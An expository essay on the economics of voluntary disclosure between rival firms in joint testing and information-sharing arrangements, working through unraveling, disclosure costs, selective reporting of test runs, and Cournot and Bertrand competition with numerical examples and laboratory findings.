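# Voluntary disclosure between competing firms in joint testing and information-sharing arrangements

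## What rival firms can tell each other, and why they hesitate

Voluntary disclosure between competitors is when one firm gives another information it was free to keep. Firms in the same market pool sales data through trade associations, their engineers swap advice, and some let rivals test their products, as the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's models. Economists have studied the practice since the early 1980s. Currarini and Feri explain in *Information sharing in oligopoly* that part of the interest came from competition policy, because a regulator who finds rivals exchanging data needs to know whether the exchange points to collusion or whether honest competitors would have made it too. The research has not produced a single answer. Darrough (1993) modelled a market with two firms and found that some firms gain by hiding information and others by sharing it,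 depending on how they compete and what the information concerns.

Two rival firms, A and B, each sell a product that could fail dangerously. A bad accident with either product would hurt both firms, because customers and regulators would turn against the whole industry. Each firm has tested its own product and given it a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the test found no danger. Neither firm knows the other's score. Each considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, so its best guess is 50. The firms could also test jointly, either by testing each other's products or by submitting both products to a common tester.

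### Results, positions and know-how

A's score is a result that can save B money. Suppose that every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that B expects to lose $1 million from accidents with A's product for every point A's score falls below 100, and that B can protect itself completely for $40 million. Without knowing the score, B expects to lose $50 million if it is unprotected, so it buys the protection. If B knew the score, it would buy protection only when the score was below 60. It would still spend the $40 million 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time it would go without protection and lose $20 million on average. B's expected cost would fall from $40 million to $32 million, so knowing the score is worth $8 million to B.

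The risk to A of revealing its score depends on how high the score is. Revealing a 95 carries little risk and may win A customers, but if A reveals a 12, B's sales staff can repeat it to every buyer.

A's position is how far ahead it is in capability, cost or time to launch. B would use this information to decide how hard to try to catch up, or whether to try at all, so the harm to A from disclosing it would come from B's reaction. B might be discouraged if A's lead is large but try harder if it is narrow. In the model in *Information Sharing in Contests*, which covers rivalry in research and development, a firm deciding on its own whether to share its information always does better to keep it private.

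Know-how is the practical skill behind A's current position, and it is the most directly useful thing B could get, since B can use it in its own product. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, and found that ten of the firms routinely traded production know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. He had picked the eleventh because others in the industry named it as an exception. An engineer who got a call from another firm would help if the information was useful but not crucial and the caller looked likely to have something to offer later. He would refuse if the information seemed vital to his own firm's position. The interviews show that such trading happens but provide little evidence of how common it is. Von Hippel's pilot interviews in other industries suggested that it was widespread among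 aerospace firms and rare or absent among makers of powdered metals.

The minimills also show how much money a firm can lose through a careless disclosure. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton on a particular shape because no other minimill could roll it. By comparison, a ton of ordinary wire rod cost a minimill about $284 to make in 1981. The firm kept the method to itself for several years, until its production people apparently explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

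In joint testing, a firm that means to reveal only a result may also reveal its position or its know-how. B's testers come for the score, but they also see what A's product can do and may work out how A built it. The minimills had the same problem with equipment suppliers, who noticed modifications while touring a plant and told others in the industry. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, makes a related distinction from society's point of view. He judges openness about safety measures plausibly beneficial, but thinks openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make a race so close that the winner cannot use any safety method that takes time. So there may be public as well as private reasons for a test to reveal only the score.

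### The game between A and B

Economists call a situation a game when each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In a game with private information, at least one party knows something relevant that another does not. Economists call this private knowledge the party's type, so A's type here is its score.

Games of this kind long seemed intractable because A's best move depends on what it thinks B's score is, but also on what it thinks B thinks A's score is, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way round this regress. One of his illustrations was a pair of firms competing on price without knowing each other's costs. In his approach, each player's type is drawn at random from a known distribution, as if from an urn holding the numbers 0 to 100, and each player sees only its own draw. Both players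 know what is in the urn, so each can use the ordinary rules of probability to work out the odds on the other's type.

A firm also updates its beliefs by those rules. If B learns for certain that A's score is above 60, it eliminates every lower score, treats the remaining scores as equally likely, and raises its guess from 50 to 80.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each firm, in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Each plan covers every score the firm might have. Each firm's beliefs must also fit the other's plan. If A plans to disclose its score only when it is above 60, B must lower its guess from 50 to 30 when A discloses nothing.

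Suppose the two firms now negotiate over a testing centre that would be worth $70 million to each and opens only if both join. Each firm would pay $1 million for every point its score falls below 100, since a weaker product is assumed to take more work, and a trade association would cover any remaining cost. If the talks fail, both firms carry on as before, and each receives its outside option, which we set at zero.

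Suppose A's score is 20. If A reports it truthfully, it pays $80 million for something worth $70 million and is $10 million worse off than if it had not joined. If A reports 90 and nobody checks, it pays $10 million and gains $60 million. An agreement is incentive compatible if no firm gains by misreporting its information, and individually rational if every firm does at least as well as under its outside option. This agreement is neither, but one with a flat fee of $50 million would be both, because the report would no longer affect the fee and every firm would gain $20 million.

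Even-handed terms do not guarantee honesty. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a mediator who asks a seller and a buyer what an object is worth to them and, if the buyer's answer is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. If the seller has no use for the object and the buyer is honest and equally likely to value it at $20 or $100, telling the truth earns the seller $30 on average. Claiming that the object is worth $80 rules out a sale to the $20 buyer but raises the price for the $100 buyer to $90, for an average of $45, so the seller does better by lying.

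The flat fee saved the testing centre, but it does not solve the problem of disclosure, because what a firm loses by disclosing depends on its score. A firm that scored 12 loses more by revealing its result than one that scored 95, even if both pay the same fee.

### Whether the rival can check

If the centre reruns A's test, A can no longer report a score of 20 as a 90. Disclosure is verifiable when the receiver can check it, so a firm can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. A firm that has run several tests can still disclose only the good results. Cheap talk, at the other extreme, is a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. If B cannot check A's claim, A may still be able to send a costly signal, such as a promise of large refunds after any accident, which a firm with a low score would find too expensive to copy.

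According to *Information Sharing (2006)*, a survey of the economics and antitrust treatment of the subject, data about past and current conduct, such as customer transactions or costs, are typically verifiable, while information about intended prices, output or new products is typically soft, meaning hard to verify. Firm B can check a test result by running the test again. Firm A's position is only partly verifiable, because B can see what A's product does today but must take A's word for when the next one will launch.

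Know-how raises a further difficulty because B cannot check it without learning it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this problem for information in general. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Suppose A has found a method that raised its score from 40 to 80. B will not pay without knowing what the method is, but if A explains it, B can use it without paying. Patents and similar rights help, as Arrow recognised, but he thought no amount of legal protection could fully secure something so intangible, because using information in production reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

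Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information before paying may judge its value by what similar information has usually been worth. In the running example, B would pay up to $8 million for A's score unseen. A score of 95 would save B $35 million, since B would skip the protection and expect to lose only $5 million, whereas a score of 30 would save it nothing. When A is selling a result, the two firms can in principle write a contract in which the price depends on the score, provided B can check it. A method is harder to describe in a contract without giving it away, although A may be able to prove that its score rose from 40 to 80 and withhold the explanation until B has paid. The minimill engineers set no price. They helped first and expected a favour later, which works only between people who expect to need each other again.

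### Deciding before the test or after it

A firm that scored 20 would reject the testing centre's terms, but it would have accepted them a month earlier, before it ran its test. The fee here again rises as the score falls, and the centre checks every score, so neither firm can lie. Before either firm has run its test, the stage economists call ex ante, each expects to pay $50 million for something worth $70 million, so both sign. At the interim stage, each firm knows its own score but not its rival's, and a firm that scored below 30 refuses because the fee is now more than the centre is worth to it. Each firm scores 30 or more with probability 0.7, so the chance that both join is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and the average gain to each firm falls from $20 million to about $17 million.

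Theorists have met the same obstacle in more general settings. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes a scheme for financing public goods that is fully efficient on paper but works only if participation is compulsory, because some participants would rather leave once they know their own type. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) constructs a case in which everyone involved might reject a rule that is efficient even after allowing for people's incentives to lie. Trade associations cannot make participation compulsory. Natarajan, Kostamis and Mersereau therefore study a firm's incentive to share after it has obtained its information, which shows whether an earlier agreement would hold. A firm that promised to publish and then scored 12 will look for a way out, and its original reasons for agreeing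 matter little unless something binds it to the promise.

What B can infer from A's decision also depends on when A makes it. If A turns the centre down before running its test, the refusal can't depend on the score, so B's guess stays at 50. If A turns it down afterwards, on the terms above, B concludes that the score is below 30 and lowers its guess to 15. If A accepts, B raises its guess to 65. Currarini and Feri note that most research on information sharing between competitors deals with the ex ante case, where the decision to share signals nothing. The interim case is harder to analyse because rivals can infer something about a firm's information from every decision it makes.

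Real firms seldom fit the ex ante case exactly. A's engineers built the product and will have suspicions about it before any formal test, so B might reasonably infer something from an early refusal too, though less than from a late one.

The calculation for the testing centre also left out the possibility that B tells customers what it has inferred. A firm that scored 25 would lose $5 million by joining, but it may then prefer that loss to having customers believe it scored 15. If such firms join, those that still refuse have a lower average score, and B lowers its guess about them further, which starts the process called unraveling.

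## When silence gives a result away

Unraveling is easiest to follow when nothing hinders disclosure. Suppose A has tested its product, everyone knows it has, and a tester will certify the score for free. A wants its customers' estimate of the score to be as high as possible. Each extra point in that estimate is worth the same to A, so we can count all of A's gains and losses in points.

If no firm ever disclosed, customers would learn nothing from silence and would estimate A's score at 50. Every firm that scored above 50 would then gain by disclosing, and a firm that scored 100 would gain 50 points. Once those firms disclose, the firms still silent are those that scored between 0 and 50, with an average of 25. A firm that scored 40 was better off silent when customers assumed it had scored 50, but now that they assume 25, it discloses too. So does every other firm above 25, and the average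 among silent firms falls to 12.5. After five rounds it is below 2. The process stops only at 0, where a firm loses nothing by staying silent.

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) made this argument. The rounds only help in following the reasoning. Customers who understand it treat silence as a 0 from the start, so every firm discloses immediately. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains why full disclosure is the only equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because no firm gains by silence if customers assume the worst of a silent firm. There is no other because, in any group of silent firms with different results, at least one would do better by disclosing.

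Firm A can reveal a score of 70 without publishing the exact figure. A certificate for "at least 70" is enough, because sceptical customers will reason that a firm able to prove 75 would have done so.

### When the audience is a competitor

Customers decide only whether to buy, but a rival can change its output or prices in response. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, extended the argument to parties who can make certifiable statements before they play a further game, such as competing in a market. They gave sufficient conditions under which the parties reveal all their private information. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, describe the case of firms that choose how much to produce and know only their own costs. Under standard conditions, if these firms decide whether to disclose after learning their costs,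 they all disclose.

The two most important conditions here are that every type of firm wants its rivals to think it is a higher type, and that each firm can certify a range in which its own type is the lowest (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, 2014). When types represent costs, a lower cost means a higher type.

An example that Goltsman and Pavlov use for a different purpose shows how silence can reveal a firm's cost. Two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 3 minus their total output. Each has a unit cost of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and can make at most 0.8 units. A low-cost firm always makes 0.8. A high-cost B makes 0.24 units when neither firm has disclosed anything, but only 0.1 when it knows that A's cost is low. A low-cost A therefore discloses its cost, because the price is higher when B makes less. Since only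 a high-cost A then stays silent, a high-cost B can infer A's cost from its silence and makes 0.33 units instead of 0.24.

Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues also gave examples in which firms do not reveal everything. A general reason is that silence may have no worst interpretation. Hagenbach and colleagues define a worst-case type as one that no other type wants to be mistaken for. Among test scores that type is 0, but plans may have no such type. Suppose A is developing a product for either hospitals or banks, and B will enter whichever market it thinks A has chosen. A therefore wants B to guess the wrong market. If B takes silence to mean hospitals, A will stay silent when it has chosen banks, and if B takes silence to mean banks, A will stay silent when it has chosen hospitals. No guess would make A disclose in both cases, so full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium.

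A rival may also have too few possible responses. In the earlier example, B goes without the $40 million protection against accidents with A's product only if it expects A's score to be above 60. Suppose A wants B to go without, perhaps because the protection blocks A's product from shared systems. A gets a certificate that its score is at least 22. Scores from 22 to 100 average 61, so B expects to lose $39 million without protection and doesn't buy it. A firm that scored 95 has no reason to reveal more, since B already goes without protection, and a firm that scored 30 can use the same certificate to avoid revealing its low score. The certificate saves B only about $0.8 million on average, a tenth of what B would save by knowing the exact score.

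Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, analyse games of this kind, in which the receiver chooses from a short list of actions. They find that full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but that equilibria with much more concealment can also exist. In the example, the outcome depends on whether B takes "at least 22" to mean 61 on average or 22 exactly. Joint testing often ends in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to connect to a rival's system, so this failure of disclosure may be common.

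Unraveling can also fail when the firm receiving the information can tailor its response closely to what it learns. If A wants to buy a licence from B and proves that it would pay up to $100 million, B can charge exactly that, and A gains nothing from revealing it. Ali and colleagues show that when full revelation never benefits the informed party, many outcomes are possible, including no disclosure.

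### When disclosure costs 10 points

Return to customers who respond to every point, but suppose that disclosing now costs A the equivalent of 10 points, whatever its score. Let t be the lowest score that a firm finds worth disclosing. The silent firms scored between 0 and t, so customers put their score at t/2. A firm that scored exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing, which leaves it with t − 10, and staying silent, which leaves it with t/2:

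t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Firms disclose only scores above 20. A firm that scored 15 would be left with 5 points if it disclosed, but gets 10 by staying silent. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) analysed disclosure costs of this kind. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost, so no firm discloses if the cost is 50 points or more.

The firms as a group gain nothing from disclosing. Customers' estimates still average 50 across all firms, because each firm that raises its own estimate lowers the estimate of those that stay silent. But the 80 per cent of firms that disclose each lose 10 points by doing so. Before testing, each firm therefore expects to end up with 42, compared with 50 if no firm could disclose. Firms that care only about their reputation with customers might therefore agree in advance to publish nothing, but those that can also use each other's results, as B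 can use A's, still have a reason to share them.

Even when an inspection is free, a firm with a good score may refuse it because a visiting tester could learn about its position or know-how. Customers who cannot tell how much sensitive information a firm has will judge its silence less harshly.

Costs also affect how firms respond to each other's disclosures. Suppose A and B both know that a component they use is faulty. If A expects B to report the fault, A has less reason to spend 10 points reporting it too. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find conditions under which costly disclosures are strategic substitutes, meaning that one party reveals less when another reveals more. Adding another informed firm can then leave the audience worse off. If concealment costs money instead, for instance because a regulator fines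 it, the disclosures become strategic complements, and each firm reveals more when the other does.

### When there may be no result

So far everyone has known that A had a score. Suppose instead that with probability q A has no result, and that A cannot prove this. Disclosure is free again. Showing that no test took place is much harder than showing what a test found. Customers now have two possible explanations for a firm's silence, so a firm with a poor score can pass for one that has nothing to report.

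Dye (1985) introduced this idea, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it. Let t again be the lowest score A would disclose. A firm that scored exactly t is indifferent, so customers' estimate of a silent firm must equal t. Firms with no result have an expected score of 50, which is 50 − t above that estimate. Firms hiding a score make up (1 − q) × t/100 of all firms and average t/2, which is t/2 below it. The two groups must balance:

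q × (50 − t) = (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2).

Multiplying both sides by 200 and collecting the terms in q gives t² = q(100 − t)². Taking square roots gives t = √q × (100 − t), and therefore

t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q).

When q is one quarter, t is 33.3. A quarter of firms have no result, and their expected score is 50. A third of the other firms, also a quarter of the total, hide scores that average 16.7. Because the two groups are the same size, their combined average is 33.3, which equals t.

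Even a small chance that a firm has no result lets other firms hide low scores. If only 1 firm in 100 has no result, the others still conceal every score below about 9. This hurts the firms that really have no result. When one firm in four has none, customers estimate the score of a silent firm at 33.3, although 50 would be fair for a firm without a result.

A firm's silence can also give its results away to competitors. Currarini and Feri note that low-cost firms would normally reveal their costs and set off unraveling, but that Jansen (2005) found this may fail when rivals are unsure whether a firm knows its own cost. Similarly, a firm that has just launched a product can plausibly say that its tests are unfinished. That excuse is weaker a year later, so a rival that has still seen no results should lower its estimate of the product's quality.

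### Choosing whether to test, and how often

In Dye's model, whether a firm has a result is random, but real firms choose whether to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed that when firms have this choice, a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Suppose testing reduces A's payoff by 1 point and the law requires any firm that tests to publish its score. If A tests, it can expect a score of 50 and a payoff of 49. A chooses not to test, because customers then know it has no result to hide and estimate its score at 50, which gives it a payoff of 50.

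Without the duty, A can test in secret. If customers still assumed that a silent firm's score was 50, A could test, publish a score above 50, and hide anything lower. Half the time it would publish a score averaging 75 and half the time it would stay at 50, for an average of 62.5, or 61.5 after the cost of the test. Customers who understand this will suspect that a silent firm has tested and hidden a low score, so they lower their estimate of it. Unraveling begins, and A ends up testing and disclosing whatever it finds, which leaves it with an average of 49 after the cost of the test.

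In this example customers learn more under the voluntary rule, but A would prefer the mandatory rule because it lets customers believe that a silent firm has no results. This depends on the test being cheap. A secret test is worth at most 12.5 points to a firm that customers rate at 50, so if testing costs more than that, customers can believe that a silent firm has not tested, even under the voluntary rule. A firm may also want the results to fix its product, which gives it a reason to test under either rule.

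A firm that can test in secret can also test repeatedly and publish only the best run. Suppose half of all products are safe, and that a safe product passes any one run 80 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. If the firm runs the test once and the product passes, the probability that it is safe is 80 per cent. But if the firm runs the test five times and reports only a pass, that probability is about 60 per cent, because a dangerous product has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. With ten runs it falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent it was before any testing.

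If customers know that there were five runs, unraveling solves the problem. They will treat every run that A doesn't show as a failure, so A shows all its passes. A can hide its bad runs only if customers are unsure how many runs there were.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a firm that publicly commits to one test and shows the result, but may then run further tests in private and publish only the results it likes. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials before starting them and run others after the drug is on sale. The law requires companies to report all of these results, but Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9 per cent of trials due to report to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the year allowed.

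In a version of their example with dollar amounts, 3 of every 12 products are safe and 9 are dangerous. A customer places no order if the chance that the product is safe is below one third, a $2 million order if it is between one third and two thirds, and a $3 million order if it is higher. If A could commit to running only one test, its best choice would be a lenient one that passes all 3 safe products and 6 of the 9 dangerous ones. A third of the products that pass would be safe, which is just enough for a $2 million order, so A would expect to earn $1.5 million per product. With a test that passed only the 3 safe products, A would expect to earn $750,000 per product, because only 3 in 12 would get an order, each for $3 million.

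Now suppose that half of all firms can run one more test in private and that customers do not know which. A firm with a safe product that has passed could run a conclusive second test and win the $3 million order. If the second test showed that the product was dangerous, the firm would hide the result and hope to keep the $2 million order. Customers can work out that, of the 9 products that pass, an average of 1.5 are safe ones whose makers prove it with a second test. Only 1.5 of the remaining 7.5, or 20 per cent, are safe, so customers stop ordering them and the lenient test no longer works. Under the formula that Dai and colleagues derive, A can expect at most about $1.31 million in any equilibrium, almost $190,000 less than if it could promise not to test again.

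A can avoid the loss if customers know exactly how many private tests it is able to run. If the number is one, A runs a second test that could not reveal anything and publishes the outcome, which proves that it has nothing left to hide. Dai and colleagues show that the loss can return when customers think many numbers are possible, and that A can come close to avoiding it when they are nearly sure of the number.

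This makes a record of the number of tests valuable in joint testing, even to the firm whose product is being tested. A common tester can publish how many runs it made, but it cannot count the runs A made in its own laboratory before submitting the product. It is therefore harder to prove that A limited its private testing than to prove that the public result is honest.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

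All these results assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. In each round, a sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would report every number above 1 and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

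Senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones. When Jin and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs, the senders who withheld more expected receivers to guess higher after silence, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers, however, were not sceptical enough about missing numbers unless they had repeated feedback. The experiment therefore undermines the assumption that receivers interpret silence correctly, but not the assumption that senders pursue their own interests.

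If some customers are too trusting, firms with low scores can benefit from staying silent. Suppose a quarter of A's customers always assume a silent firm scored 50, while the rest correctly work out the average score of the silent firms. If firms disclose scores above t, customers' average estimate of a silent firm's score is one quarter of 50 plus three quarters of t/2. This must equal t, so t = 20, the same cut-off as when disclosure cost 10 points. The silent firms average 10, so the trusting customers overrate them by 40 points on average.

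A competitor is probably harder to fool than the participants in this experiment. B's engineers run similar tests, know which results a firm would normally have, and have a commercial reason to ask about a missing one. This is speculation, though, since the receivers in the experiment were individuals guessing a number. Jansen and Pollak have run an experiment closer to the case of two competing firms. The finding about feedback also gives some reason for doubt, because participants who received feedback could compare their guess with the true number after each round, whereas B may learn what A withheld only after an accident, or never.

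## How disclosure changes a rival's prices and output

When B changes its output or prices in response to a disclosure, A may gain or lose, depending on how the two firms compete and whether B also learns something about its own business from the information.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. If B produces more, the price falls and A does best to produce less, so the firms' outputs are normally strategic substitutes. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and serve whoever wants to buy. If B raises its price, some of its customers turn to A, which can then charge more too, so the firms' prices are normally strategic complements.

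### Four worked cases

Suppose firms A and B sell identical products that cost nothing to make. If they make Q thousand units in total, the price is a − Q dollars, where a measures the strength of demand and is equally likely to be 60 or 120. A knows the value of a because it has tested the technology behind both products, but B does not. A's best output, in thousands of units, is half the difference between a and B's output, and A's profit in thousands of dollars is then the square of its own output.

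Suppose A has committed in advance to disclosing nothing. B makes 30 whether demand is weak or strong, while A makes 15 when it is weak and 45 when it is strong, and A earns $1,125,000 on average. If A has instead committed to disclosing, both firms make 20 when demand is weak and 40 when it is strong, and A's average falls to $1,000,000. B's average rises from $900,000 to $1,000,000, but this gain is smaller than A's loss.

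Suppose instead that everyone knows a is 120 and B's cost is $30 a unit, but only A knows whether its own cost is $0 or $60, which are equally likely. If A hides its cost, its output and profit are the same as when it hid the state of demand. If A discloses its cost, B cuts its output to 20 when A's cost is low and raises it to 40 when A's cost is high. A then produces 50 units at the low cost or 10 at the high cost, and its average profit rises to $1,300,000. A gains more from B's lower output when its cost is low than it loses from B's higher output when its cost is high, because it sells more units when its cost is low.

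When firms compete on price, the results reverse. Suppose each firm sells a − 2p + r thousand units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and production is again free. If A hides the state of demand, B charges $30 regardless. If A reveals that demand is strong, B charges $40, which lets A charge $40 too instead of $37.50. If A reveals that demand is weak, both prices fall to $20, but A loses less from this than it gains from revealing strong demand.

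For the remaining case, suppose a is 90, B's cost is zero, and A's cost is either $0 or $30. B charges $32 if it doesn't know A's cost, $30 if it learns the cost is low, and $34 if it learns the cost is high. Disclosure therefore makes B cut its price when A's profit on each unit is largest, so A does slightly better by hiding its cost.

| What the firms choose | What A knows | A's average profit if it hides this | A's average profit if it discloses this |
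|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Demand | $1,125,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Output | Its own cost | $1,125,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Price | Demand | $1,912,500 | $2,000,000 |
| Price | Its own cost | $1,170,500 | $1,156,000 |

*Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) shows the same pattern when both firms have private information. Firms that must choose a policy in advance commit to disclosing their information if they compete in output and it concerns their costs, or if they compete in prices and it concerns demand. In the other two cases, they commit to withholding it.

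Without a commitment, a firm finds it harder to stay silent. When the firms compete in output and A finds that demand is weak, it earns $400,000 by revealing this and only $225,000 by hiding it. B will therefore take silence to mean strong demand, and unraveling leaves A with the $1,000,000 average it wanted to avoid. Darrough finds that firms in this position disclose virtually everything. Firms that compete in prices and know their own costs seldom disclose, at least when their products are close substitutes.

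### Raith's general model

By the early 1990s economists had worked out many such cases, and the results seemed to turn on small details. Raith (1996) built a model that includes nearly all of them. In the version that Currarini and Feri give, firm i earns

πᵢ = α(τᵢ) + (β + γτᵢ − δsᵢ)sᵢ − εsᵢ × (the sum of its rivals' s).

Here s is a firm's choice of output or price, and α is a part of profit that this choice does not affect. The uncertain part of the firm's demand or cost is τ, and the part that everyone knows is β. γ is 1 when the uncertainty concerns demand and −1 when it concerns costs. δ measures how fast a firm's returns shrink as it expands, and ε measures how much its rivals' choices reduce those returns. The choices are strategic substitutes when ε is positive and strategic complements when it is negative. For firms that choose output, the ratio ε/δ is near 0 if their products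 are nearly unrelated and equals 1 if the products are identical, as in the first two worked cases.

No firm observes τ directly. Each gets a signal, which is its own τ plus some random error. Raith's results cover three cases:

- **Common value:** τ is the same for every firm, as when all of them face the same uncertain demand.
- **Independent values:** one firm's τ and signal reveal nothing about another's.
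- **Perfect signals:** each firm knows its own τ exactly, though it may not know its rivals'.

A's disclosure can then affect B in two ways. B may learn about its own profits, which helps A if the firms' choices are complements and hurts A if they are substitutes. B may also learn about A's profits, and so about what A will do, which always helps A in this model.

The first worked case shows both effects. When B learns that demand is strong, it adds 15 to its planned output of 30 because its own prospects are better. It then takes off 5 because it realises that A will make 40, not the 30 it had expected. B therefore makes 40, and A is worse off. When A discloses its cost, B learns nothing about its own demand or cost, so only the effect that helps A remains.

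With independent values or perfect signals, B learns nothing new about its own τ from disclosure. Disclosing is then a dominant strategy, a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. It is also dominant with a common value and strategic complements, because both effects benefit the discloser. With a common value and strategic substitutes, the harmful effect is stronger, so hiding is dominant. Gal-Or (1985) had already shown that not sharing is the only equilibrium when firms choose output and are uncertain about demand.

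Currarini and Feri emphasise that these differences depend on how accurate and how closely related the firms' signals are, whereas many economists had attributed them to whether the uncertainty was about demand or cost. In joint testing, a flaw in a component that both firms use is close to a common value, while a flaw in A's own design is closer to an independent one.

The profit formula does not cover firms that compete in prices and are uncertain about costs, because a firm's cost then also determines how much it gains when its rival raises its price. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* uses Raith's model to study this case and finds that hiding costs is a dominant strategy for any number of firms, which agrees with the last line of the table.

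### Sharing only with firms that share

So far each firm has decided alone whether to disclose and has received its rivals' information either way, but an agreement can change this. Consider two firms, A and B, that choose output and face the same uncertain demand, with ε/δ equal to 0.5. Their signals are half noise, so a firm whose research puts demand 20 above normal should expect it to be only 10 above. In a market of suitable size, each firm earns an extra $49,000 by using what it knows if both hide their signals, and an extra $53,000 if both share. If only A shares, A earns an extra $40,000 and B an extra $61,000.

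Both firms would rather both share, which gives each of them 53, than both hide, which gives each 49. But each would hide if it were free to. By hiding, A gets 61 instead of 53 if B shares, and 49 instead of 40 if B hides.

Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, showed how quid pro quo sharing solves this problem. A firm that withholds its own signal no longer receives its rival's, so withholding earns it 49 instead of 61, and both firms share. There is also an equilibrium in which neither firm shares, because a firm that shares alone gets nothing back. Kirby surveyed 64 trade associations and found that 24 ran an information exchange, and eight of those gave the results only to participating firms.

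An industry-wide pool becomes less attractive as the number of firms grows, because more rivals respond to the same information. *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2007) restates Raith's limits for the common-value case. With n firms, pooling always raises profits when ε/δ is below 2/(n + 1) and never does when the ratio is above 2/(√n + 1). Between these limits, the effect on profits depends on the signals.

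With ε/δ at 0.5, two firms are below their limit of 2/3, but three firms are exactly at theirs, so a gain from pooling is no longer guaranteed for every kind of signal. In Kirby's version of the model, where the errors in different firms' signals are unrelated, three firms still gain unless their signals are perfect, but the gain shrinks as the signals get closer to perfect. When the signals are half noise, which counts as 50 per cent accuracy, pooling raises their extra profit from 40 to about 42. Four firms gain only if their signals are less than about 42 per cent accurate, and nine or more firms always lose.

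A pool can also survive when its members would be better off without it. In the four-firm example, each firm earns 33.1 if nobody shares and 32.7 if everyone does. But a firm that leaves while the other three keep sharing earns only 26.9, so no firm leaves. In Kirby's model, pooling always increases buyers' expected gain from their purchases. She suggests this may be why governments often collect industry statistics that the firms would not exchange.

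If two of the four firms instead made a private agreement, each would earn 36.5, more than under either industry-wide arrangement, and the two firms left out would earn 30.0 each. The partners' signals help them predict what the other two firms will do, while those firms learn nothing. Currarini and Feri find that when nobody is sharing and ε/δ is below 2/3, some pair of firms always gains from such an agreement, however many rivals it has. If the products are more alike, a private agreement can still be profitable, provided there are enough other firms and the signals are related closely enough.

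Such a partnership may not stay exclusive, since the firms left out have reason to make agreements of their own. If every pair of firms has an agreement, no firm gains by cancelling a single one. But exclusion can also last. In Currarini and Feri's example of four firms with identical products, three firms may share information and refuse the fourth, although it would like to join. When the firms' signals are closely related, the three already know most of what the fourth could tell them.

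### What people disclosed in the laboratory

The argument in the last two sections assumed that firms commit to whether they will disclose before they learn anything. *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2014) studies two firms that decide afterwards. Demand is either weak or strong and, as in Dye's model, a firm may have nothing to disclose, so its silence does not fully reveal what it knows.

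Firms that compete in output should reveal weak demand, to discourage the rival from producing, and hide strong demand. Firms that compete in prices should do the opposite, because a rival that knows demand is strong will charge more.

Differences between the firms can reverse the prediction for output. Suppose weak demand is very likely, and A seldom learns the state of demand while B nearly always does. B will normally assume that A is uninformed, expects a weak market and plans to produce little. If A knows that demand is strong and proves it, B probably learns nothing new about demand, but it now expects A to produce more, so it cuts its own output. A should therefore reveal strong demand and hide weak demand.

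Jansen and Pollak tested these predictions on 210 students, most of whom had studied business or economics, with 30 playing each of seven versions of the game. After 20 practice rounds in which everyone knew the state of demand, the students played 50 rounds in which they could disclose or hide what they had learned. The table shows how often informed players disclosed. Where the table does not list a probability of learning demand, the player who could learn it did so 90 per cent of the time.

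| Version of the game | Disclosed weak demand | Disclosed strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| Output, identical products, one firm can learn demand | 97.8% | 46.4% |
| Output, identical products, both firms have a 90% chance | 85.5% | 56.1% |
| Output, identical products, unequal chances: firm with 30% | 87.7% | 56.5% |
| Same version: firm with 90% | 87.9% | 34.4% |
| As above, but demand is weak 90% of the time: firm with 30% | 93.5% | 36.6% |
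| Same version: firm with 90% | 84.7% | 32.6% |
| Output, differing products, one firm can learn demand | 81.8% | 13.6% |
| Price, differing products, one firm can learn demand | 38.9% | 94.7% |
| Price, differing products, both firms have a 90% chance | 41.9% | 84.5% |

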